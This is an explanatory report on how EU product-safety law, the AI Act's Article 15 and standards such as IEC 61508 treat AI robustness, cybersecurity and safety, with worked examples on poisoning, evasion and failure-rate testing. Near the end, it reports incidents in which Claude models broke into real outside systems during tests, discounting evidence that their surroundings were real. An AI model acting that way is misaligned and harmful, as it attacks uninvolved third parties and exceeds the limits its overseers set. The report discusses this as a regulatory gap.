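# Standards for the robustness, security and safety of AI systems: product-safety law, AI-specific cybersecurity standards and the gap between them

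## Safety, security and robustness, and how standards relate to law

Rules on the robustness, security and safety of AI systems are either binding laws or technical standards, which committees of experts write and companies mostly follow by choice. Many of these rules predate modern AI. The laws are largely product-safety laws for sectors such as machinery, medical devices and vehicles, and the security standards were largely written for ordinary software. Documents written specifically for AI are recent, and few set a level of performance that a system must reach.

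The central law in Europe is the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Its strictest requirements apply to AI systems classed as "high-risk" because of their use or the product they are part of. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Engineers, security specialists and lawyers use these words differently, and the word chosen to describe a failure can determine which rule applies.

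### A camera that misses a person

A camera system can stop a machine when a person comes near. A trained model examines each image for people, and a controller halts the machine when the model finds one. If a worker walks up and the machine keeps running, the lens may be dirty, or the worker may be wearing a pattern designed to make such models overlook people. Someone may also have tampered with the training data months earlier, so that the model learned to ignore anyone in a yellow vest.

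Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people or property, whatever the cause. The idea comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of standards, better known as Guide 51, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the tolerable level depends on the context and on society's current values. A safe machine can therefore still hurt someone. ISO/IEC warn that the public often misreads the word, and they advise drafters to avoid it where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

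Guide 51 also sets an order for reducing risk. Designers first try to remove the hazard itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. The camera is a protective device, so it is used where the designers could not remove the moving parts. The guide lets drafters choose who judges how much risk is tolerable. The committee can assess known hazards itself and put the resulting value in the standard, or it can provide a procedure and leave the assessment to the manufacturer.

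### Robustness, cybersecurity and accuracy

The dirty lens is a problem of robustness, the degree to which a system keeps performing correctly when its inputs or surroundings change. *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, gives a similar engineering definition from 2010: correct function despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency NIST that is now under revision, adds to the usual meaning that a robust system should limit harm when it meets a setting nobody expected. On this view, a camera that can no longer see properly should stop the machine.

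The crafted pattern and the tampered data are cybersecurity problems. Cybersecurity protects a system against people who deliberately try to alter, misuse, steal or disable it. The pattern is an evasion attack, which uses crafted inputs to make a trained model err. Tampering with the data is poisoning, which corrupts training data or a pre-trained component so that the resulting model misbehaves. The official preview of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282 on the cybersecurity of AI systems, defines both attacks. Its example of a deceptive input, an artificial noise pattern that misleads an image-recognition system, is similar to the case of the worker's jacket.

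Accuracy is the closeness of a system's outputs to the truth. In machine learning, the word usually means the share of all predictions that are correct, which can be misleading. If one image in a hundred shows a person, a camera that never reports anyone is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every person. NIST recommends that developers consider the rates of false alarms and misses, and measure accuracy on test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

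A second example is software that reads medical scans and marks suspected tumours. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a new X-ray machine can change the format or presentation of the images, so the model receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. Because nobody attacked the system, a resulting drop in accuracy is a failure of robustness rather than security. It also becomes a failure of safety if a missed tumour goes untreated.

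| Case | What happens | Notion under Article 15 | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Images degrade by accident | Robustness | Yes |
| Crafted pattern on clothing | Evasion | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| Tampered training images | Poisoning | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| New X-ray machine | Images differ from the training images | Robustness | Yes |
| Scan altered pixel by pixel | Evasion | Cybersecurity | Yes |
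| Thief rebuilds the scan model from its answers | Confidentiality attack | Cybersecurity | Not in itself |

Cybersecurity can fail without putting anyone in danger, as the stolen model shows. Safety can also fail in a system that is robust and secure, for example when a camera recognises the worker at once, in any light and under any attack, but the machine takes too long to stop.

### Where the notions overlap

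Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to inputs crafted to deceive a model. The Act treats this resistance as a matter of cybersecurity, so Nolte and colleagues match the Act's "robustness" only with the research on accidental changes. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission still counted resilience to attack as part of "technical robustness and safety". The Commission first moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act, though the older usage survives in one recital (a non-binding explanatory paragraph).

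EU law already had a wider definition of cybersecurity before the AI Act, in the Cybersecurity Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). That act defines a cyber threat as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could damage or disrupt network and information systems or harm their users. The definition doesn't require intent, so it includes accidents such as a flooded server room. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict between the two acts, because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of the cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires, to the extent that the certificate covers those requirements. The conflict is real, but it probably affects terminology more than protection, because a high-risk system must be both robust and secure, and an accident that falls outside one duty falls under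 the other.

Sorting failures by intent gives odd results in borderline cases, though. Suppose the pattern on the jacket is an ordinary fashion print that happens to confuse the model. The image, the error and the injury are the same, but the failure is now one of robustness rather than security. Or suppose the worker puts on a crafted pattern himself because the constant stops slow him down. Article 15(5) concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and an employee at his own machine fits that description poorly. He fits better under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Drafters of safety standards have to consider such misuse.

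### Laws and four kinds of standard

A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can enforce it. A standard is a technical document that nobody has to follow unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Standards differ a good deal in how much they specify.

A management system standard sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. The best-known example is ISO 9001, on quality management. It consists largely of process requirements, which require an organisation to carry out and document an activity but do not specify the result. The certificate covers the organisation rather than its products, so a certified firm could still consistently make poor cameras.

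A guidance standard gives advice but sets no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. One example is ISO 31000, on risk management, which Ireland's standards body, NSAI, marks as "for guidance only" in *ISO 31000 Risk Management*. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* separates management system standards that contain requirements (Type A) from those that only give guidance (Type B). ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, is also guidance, judging by the ISO abstract reproduced on the web page *ISO/IEC 27090*. The Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), lists its publication date as 14 October 2026.

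A test method standard specifies how to measure something. EVS, Estonia's standards body, says in *Types of standards* that such a standard may cover sampling, statistical methods and the sequence of tests. ISO 6507, the Vickers hardness test, is typical. A laboratory presses a diamond point into a piece of metal with a known force and measures the dent. The customer or another standard sets the required hardness.

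A performance specification states a quantity, how to measure it and the value it must reach. Under ISO 20345, the standard for safety footwear, for example, a tester strikes the toecap with an energy of 200 joules, and a stated number of millimetres of clearance must remain for the toes. A similar specification for the camera would state what share of approaching people it must detect, at which distances and in what light, and how to test this.

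### Who writes standards, and how they gain legal effect

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. The national bodies send experts to technical committees, which draft the standards. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, with one subcommittee for AI and another for security. ISO/IEC 27090 came from the security subcommittee.

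Europe has three recognised standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It considers international standards for adoption and writes its own to support EU law, as a fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité explains. One of its working groups deals only with cybersecurity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is a government agency, and its AI frameworks are voluntary.

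Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the work of the JTC 21 committee. In its reply, the European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint, because the committee's member list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

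Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" in general terms and left the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. If the Commission finds the standard satisfactory, it cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A product that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that the product complies.

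Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the law and the product, either the manufacturer or an outside body carries it out. A notified body is an outside body that a member state has designated for this work and reported to the Commission.

An international standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act just because it covers the same subject. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, as a basis for the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act, and found it unsuitable. The standard and the Act rest on different ideas of risk, and their management systems have different aims. The Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act when it responded to the Ombudsman's inquiry of September 2025, so providers could not rely on the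 presumption.

### What Article 15 demands

The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, they apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those connected with a regulated product.

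Under the general rule in paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, through means such as backup and fail-safe plans. For the camera, the measures could be a second sensor, a stop whenever the image degrades, and a cleaning schedule for the lens. Systems that keep learning in use need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. For example, scan software could learn its own mistakes from reports written with its help.

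Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning of data or of pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". Nolte and colleagues find that the term "model flaws" has no established counterpart in machine-learning research.

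None of these paragraphs contains a number. A provider of scan software must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum, and the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for measuring the right level. Nolte and colleagues work out what "appropriate" means from neighbouring articles. The provider has to consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, balance the requirements against one another, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The maker of the camera still cannot tell from these criteria whether missing one person in ten thousand is too many.

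The wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks, since a system must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers mainly control the causes of accidents but don't control attackers. The camera example only partly fits this explanation, because the factory using the camera mostly controls whether the lens is dirty, while the provider chose the training data that somebody poisoned.

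There is a decent argument for leaving numbers out of the Act, because it covers both university admissions software and medical device software, and no single figure could serve both. Harmonised standards are the natural place for such figures, and the checklist the European Commission will use to assess them requires reproducible tests and text clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The drafts are some way from supplying figures. The project for a German edition of the part on accuracy began only on 4 August 2026, according to the entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The published scope of the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, in ELOT's *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the criteria.

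## Why AI safety rules rest on product-safety law

Article 15 gives no figures because EU product law usually leaves such detail to standards. It also makes the manufacturer responsible for the finished product, whatever technology is inside it. The AI Act applies this method to AI, partly by attaching its requirements to products that other laws already covered.

### The method since 1985

Until the 1980s, European directives often contained the technical details. Governments had to agree on these unanimously, one kind of product at a time, and the technology could change before they finished. On 7 May 1985 the Council, where the governments meet, resolved to limit future directives to essential requirements, which leave the means of protection to the manufacturer. A 2008 reform, the New Legislative Framework, gave these laws a common template. The 2021 proposal for a new machinery law adopted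 parts of this template for consistency with other sectors (EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)202* reproduces the proposal's recitals).

An essential requirement in machinery law obliges manufacturers to design control systems that prevent hazardous situations, whether the system uses a mechanical relay, a conventional program or a trained model. A manufacturer that fits a person-detecting camera to a machine first lists the hazards and the essential requirements that apply to them. It then meets those requirements through harmonised standards or its own solution, documents the result, completes the conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The manufacturer is responsible for the whole machine, even if the camera came from a supplier.

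Product-safety requirements are not tied to a particular technology, so an old law can cover a new technology without amendment. But the law may not help with failures its drafters had never encountered. The Machinery Directive of 2006 does not mention attackers. Its successor, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, but it does not name evasion or poisoning attacks.

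### Why legislators fitted AI into it

AI safety rules rest on product-safety law partly because of the EU's legal powers. Most of the AI Act is based on Article 114 of the EU treaty, as is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. That article lets the EU harmonise national rules so that its internal market works, and laws based on it tend to regulate what companies place on the market.

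Product law also came with regulators and assessors. National market surveillance authorities can already demand documents, test products and order recalls, and notified bodies already examine medical devices before sale. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026), a commentary for the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so Olbrechts expects a separate procedure for the AI part to add no meaningful check. But these assessors know devices better than they know AI models, and Olbrechts concedes that not every notified body has specialist AI skills. *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), from the German medical technology association BVMed, listed the availability of notified bodies authorised under the AI Act among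 the elements still missing in March 2026.

The strongest reason is probably that product-safety specialists know the hazards. The harm done when a camera misses a person depends on the machine, since a slow conveyor may bruise an arm while a press may crush it. Machine-safety engineers know how long a press takes to stop and how fast people walk towards it, so they can calculate how early the camera has to react. People drafting a law for all AI systems have no such information to work from.

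The EU's new Product Liability Directive also expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove a defect, but courts must presume one if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The essential requirements can therefore affect liability for a product as well as whether it can be sold. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but later withdrew it.

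These reasons explain why AI rules build on sector law, but not why the EU also added an AI law. The official explanation is in the recitals of the 2026 regulation, which list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI, and describe the Act as a complement to sector laws.

### How the Act attaches to a product

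The European Commission reads Article 6(1) of the Act as making an AI system high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. Annex III separately lists uses, such as recruitment, that can also make a system high-risk.

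According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), Section A of Annex I contains laws based on the New Legislative Framework, and Section B contains other EU product laws. The original Section A, in the European Union's *List of Union harmonisation legislation*, included machinery, toys, recreational boats, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B covers cars, tractors, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways, among others. In several of these sectors a public authority approves each vehicle type or aircraft design against detailed technical rules, many of them agreed internationally.

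The provider of a Section A product must meet both the AI Act and the sector law, and the sector's usual conformity assessment covers both. For a Section B product, the sector law is meant to incorporate the AI requirements, so Article 15 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. The parts of the Act that do apply are mainly the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, and a set of amendments to the sector laws. Those amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules for the sector, but they set no deadline and no minimum level of protection.

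### What changed in July 2026

The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B, on stricter terms than those for cars or aircraft. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards cited under the AI Act is presumed to meet the new machinery requirements.

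| | Section A, e.g. medical devices | Machinery | Rest of Section B, e.g. cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Article 15 apply directly? | Yes | No | No |
| Source of the AI requirements | AI Act | Delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation | Commission rules under the sector law |
| Link to the AI Act | Full, unless the Commission limits a duty | Must reflect listed provisions and give consistent protection | Must take requirements into account |
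| Date | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 | None set |

This arrangement is vulnerable to delay, because if the delegated acts are late, the AI Act's requirements do not come back into force for machinery in the meantime. Delay is a realistic possibility. Guidelines on classification were due under the AI Act by 2 February 2026, and in May the Commission was still consulting on a draft.

The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. The old definition covered parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people or property. The new text adds that a part performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health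 and safety.

The change is therefore smaller than the list of exclusions suggests. A factory camera used only to count finished parts is not a safety component. It becomes one if a wrong count could restart the machine while a worker is reaching into it, however the provider describes its intended purpose. Most disputes will probably concern the consequences of a failure.

The third change, Article 2(13), concerns the laws that remain in Section A. It lets the Commission limit specific duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 15, where the sector law gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. It can compare the laws' wording and procedures, but it will find it hard to show that they protect people equally well against robustness failures when neither gives a figure for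 the share of errors it tolerates.

### The camera and the scan software under the new rules

The camera that stops a machine is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Whether it meets the condition about outside assessment is less clear. The Machinery Regulation always requires an outside body for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but it is arguable whether a model that no longer changes after training has such behaviour. If it does not, the camera is still on a list of devices that detect people, and its maker can do the assessment itself if it fully applies harmonised standards. The answer could decide whether the new machinery requirements cover the camera, because they will cover only systems that Article 6(1) classes as high-risk.

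If the camera is high-risk, its maker will have to follow the Commission's delegated acts instead of Article 15. How well the camera must resist clothing designed to fool it, or poisoned training data, will depend on the wording of those acts. The factory will also no longer be covered by the AI Act's rules for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. Those rules require human oversight and monitoring, but the delegated acts do not have to reflect them. Workplace safety law still requires the employer to provide safe equipment, though it was not written specifically for trained models.

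The scan software is itself a medical device, so it doesn't matter whether it is also a safety component. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) puts software that informs diagnosis in at least class IIa, and devices in that class need assessment by a notified body. The software therefore meets both conditions, and Article 15 will apply directly because medical devices remain in Section A.

Article 2(13) could still remove some of the provider's duties under Article 15. The MDR requires reliable software and state-of-the-art information security, and the Commission might find that some of these requirements match those in the AI Act. A match with Article 15(5) looks doubtful, because the MDR does not mention poisoning or evasion. Article 2(13) does not affect the hospital's duties as a deployer, because it does not cover the article that contains them.

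A larger change may follow from the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to revise the medical device laws, which would also amend Annex I (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) that the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework. At the end of September, as the EU's health ministers met, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act in this way (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

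### Sector rules or one law for every sector

The July amendments were a compromise. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that moved Section A laws, including those on medical devices, into Section B. Germany wanted relief for industry, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to push for exemptions for industrial AI, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The Council resisted such a broad move. It was concerned that sector laws do not adequately address the risks of AI, according to *EU legislators reach agreement on AI digital omnibus regulation*, by the law firm Matheson. The deal reached on 7 May moved only machinery into Section B.

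Supporters of sector rules say that the AI Act mostly repeats them. The German machine builders' association VDMA, in PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, argues that machine safety law is already strict and covers the use of AI. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the machinery move saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in its first year of compliance. This figure is an upper limit from an interested party, and part of the cost will return when the delegated acts take effect. DIGITALEUROPE also refers to "double conformity assessment", although the AI Act already made its requirements part of the sector's own assessment.

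Olbrechts's better argument is that an assessor can judge an AI error only in its clinical context. The danger of a wrong reading from a continuous glucose monitor, for example, depends on what the patient does next, and device assessors examine that. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo reaches a similar conclusion about standards. The AI Act's standards are meant to serve healthcare, law enforcement and education, and Raposo expects a standard that works in one sector to be "close to meaningless" in another.

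Opponents deny that there is much duplication. BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the consumer organisation signed with three other groups on 5 May, argues that the laws in Section A generally do not address AI-specific risks. It says that rewriting the AI requirements into about twelve laws, each with its own definitions and enforcement, would add complexity. In the letter's example, the EU's new toy safety rules rely on the AI Act to manage AI risks, so removing toys from the Act would leave a gap in both laws. Doctors, hospitals and conformity assessment bodies had joined consumer groups in an earlier letter that BEUC published in April. The testing companies TÜV and Dekra also signed an appeal to keep the Act's scope, according to ALLAI's *Open Letter*. Like manufacturers, testing companies have a commercial interest in assessment rules.

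In Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu also object that medical-device law mainly addresses manufacturers, while many failures arise in hospitals, where staff must decide when to trust a result. They add that moving medical devices to Section B would make the safeguards depend on later acts and standards with no guaranteed date or content. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects more broadly that harms from AI "do not fit neatly into product safety boxes". A system can be physically safe and still treat some groups of people worse than others.

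Olbrechts replies that a move to Section B would not remove the AI requirements, since device assessors would check them under device law. Olbrechts agrees with the critics that the timing risk is real, and asks the Commission to write specific AI requirements into device law with clear application dates. The machinery amendment partly takes this approach by setting a date and a required level of protection, but it does not address the objection about deployers.

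Both camps are partly right about robustness and security. Sector experts are better placed to decide how many people or tumours a system may miss, because the answer depends on the product. Attacks on trained models vary much less between products. Someone who poisons a set of images uses similar techniques whether the images show workers or lungs, so describing poisoning separately a dozen times would mostly waste effort. It makes sense to share one set of threats and test methods and to set the required values for each product. Moving a law from one section of Annex I to the other does not produce the shared set or the required values.

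Both arrangements also need people who can carry out the assessments. Raposo points out that notified bodies able to work across the relevant laws are still scarce, so a simpler procedure may change little in practice.

### An AI agent that belongs to no regulated product

Both camps mostly argue about products that a product-safety law already covers. A general-purpose AI agent is software that takes a goal from its user, plans the steps and carries them out through a browser, a command line or other programs. It is usually neither a machine nor a medical device, and its provider does not sell it as a safety component, so Article 6(1) does not cover it.

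Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, may not cover the agent either. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the European Commission determines from the information and documentation that the provider supplies. If the provider offers the agent for general office work and excludes recruitment and the other listed uses, Article 15 will normally not apply. A company that then adapts the agent to rank job applicants itself becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give that company documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

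The Act does have separate duties for the general-purpose models inside such agents. All providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them and respect copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their infrastructure against attack. The Act doesn't set a level of performance for any of these duties. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the Commission has not yet requested standards for these models. It refers providers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

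These duties fit some recent incidents badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

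The victims had not bought or used any AI product. Even if Article 15 had applied, it would have fit poorly, because its cybersecurity rules protect AI systems from attackers, and here the AI system was the attacker. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, also deals mainly with attacks on products. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks comes closest, but it depends on the provider's judgement about large-scale risk and sets no test that a particular agent must pass.

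Product law mainly regulates goods on their way to the market, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches it. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the kind of tests in which these incidents happened, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as deliberately gathering data outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental internet connection does not easily fit that definition. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. If it does, it will probably have to take a position on the exemption.

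The 2026 regulation settles who supervises many agents. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model, with exceptions that include systems related to products under Annex I. The Office receives the powers of a market surveillance authority, including inspections and recalls, so its enforcement tools come from product law even when it supervises systems that product law doesn't cover. But these powers only help when a duty has been breached, and few of the Act's duties apply to the agent itself if it is outside the high-risk categories.

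The agent is a problem for both sides of the debate. No sector-specific law covers it. The AI Act applies across sectors, but its strictest requirements still apply only when a regulated product or a listed use is involved. If an agent deletes a customer's family photographs, the customer may have a claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers the destruction of private data, but no EU law specifies how rare such deletions must be.

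### Medical devices and vehicles in the United States

The United States relies on sector law even more heavily, since no federal statute sets safety requirements for AI across sectors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that analyses medical scans as a medical device. To sell most AI devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, rather than that it meets a fixed figure. In 2022 Congress added cybersecurity duties for connected devices and allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, which can include retraining a model. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have also incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard on quality management for medical devices, making it largely mandatory in the United States, although it remains voluntary in Europe.

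In the United States, car manufacturers certify for themselves that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, whereas in the EU an authority must approve a car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles and order recalls. The governing statute requires the standards to be in "objective terms", so they tend to contain figures and test procedures. For example, the agency's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking specifies tests in which a car must avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy at set speeds, in daylight and in darkness. The rule applies whether a trained model or a conventional program detects the pedestrian. It comes closer than anything in the AI Act to the specification that the factory camera lacks, and the agency could write it because the agency regulates one kind of product with a well-known hazard.

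## Functional safety standards and trained models

The American braking test shows whether a car stops for a dummy on the day of the test, but gives little information about how often the braking system will fail over years of driving. Engineers address that question through functional safety. Their general standard, IEC 61508, covers protective systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Committees have adapted it for particular sectors, including road vehicles (ISO 26262) and machinery (IEC 62061).

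### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, to guard against one specific hazardous event. *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats this definition from IEC 61508. If the factory camera guards a press, its safety function is to stop the press before an approaching person can reach it. The lens, the trained model, the controller and the switch that cuts the power perform this function together.

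The chain can fail in two ways. In a random hardware failure, a part such as a transistor breaks at an unpredictable moment. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove it. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are systematic. A program with a mistake fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the mistake.

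The greater the risk, the more dependable the safety function must be. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act continuously or often, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. Functions that rarely have to act are rated on a separate scale, based on the probability that they fail when needed. The last column of the table comes from a calculation explained below.

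| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, in words | Failure-free testing needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in a million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

Engineers can calculate the rate of dangerous failures for hardware. Suppose that in ten million hours the camera's electronics fail dangerously twice, the controller once and the power switch three times. Those six failures give a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the band for SIL 2. Manufacturers have such figures because they have sold large numbers of similar parts and counted the failures. IEC has added guidance to the forthcoming third edition of the standard on estimating failure rates, with confidence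 intervals, from field data.

### Rigour in place of a measured failure rate

For software, IEC 61508 requires more rigorous development at higher safety integrity levels, not a measured failure rate. The published scope of BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a 2025 draft of the part on software, requires techniques "graded against the required systematic capability". Systematic capability is a rating from one to four of how much confidence a component's development gives that it is free of systematic faults.

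Testing requirements become stricter at higher levels. At a low level, tests may only need to execute every statement in the program. At higher levels they should also take every branch, and at the highest they should show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. According to IEC's list of changes, the third edition adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before.

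This approach has a good rationale, since systematic failures come from mistakes and careful development removes mistakes. But there is little measured evidence that the techniques for level 3 make software ten times as reliable as those for level 2, although the hardware bands differ by that factor. The grading depends on the committee's judgement and on long experience with conventional software, which doesn't automatically carry over to trained models, since nobody wrote them line by line.

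### What testing alone would take

The alternative is to run the system and count failures. Suppose a company wants to show by testing alone that its camera system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The company can claim 95 per cent confidence when a system exactly at the limit would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test:

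e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

If λ is one dangerous failure per million hours, T is about three million hours, or 340 years, of testing without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 540 years.

A thousand cameras running in parallel would need only about four months, so a large company could collect the hours. The assumptions are harder to satisfy. Transistors in different cameras mostly fail independently, but every copy of a trained model makes the same mistake on the same image. If the model overlooks people carrying large cardboard boxes, a thousand cameras could pass the test in factories without such boxes and then fail on their first day in a parcel depot.

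The errors of a single camera are also correlated from one image to the next. Successive images of the same person in the same light are nearly identical, so a model that misses the person in the first will probably miss them in the next few. A system that processes thirty images a second therefore gets fewer than thirty independent chances each second to notice someone.

The calculation also assumes that test conditions match those in use, with rare situations in the right proportions, and that the testers notice every failure. In a working factory, they can do that only if they have a second way of knowing that a person was there. The hours also count only for the version tested. IEC 61508 gives some credit for long service without trouble, under the heading "proven in use", and IEC has revised the annex on it for the third edition. A model that its maker retrains every few months has little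 chance to earn this credit.

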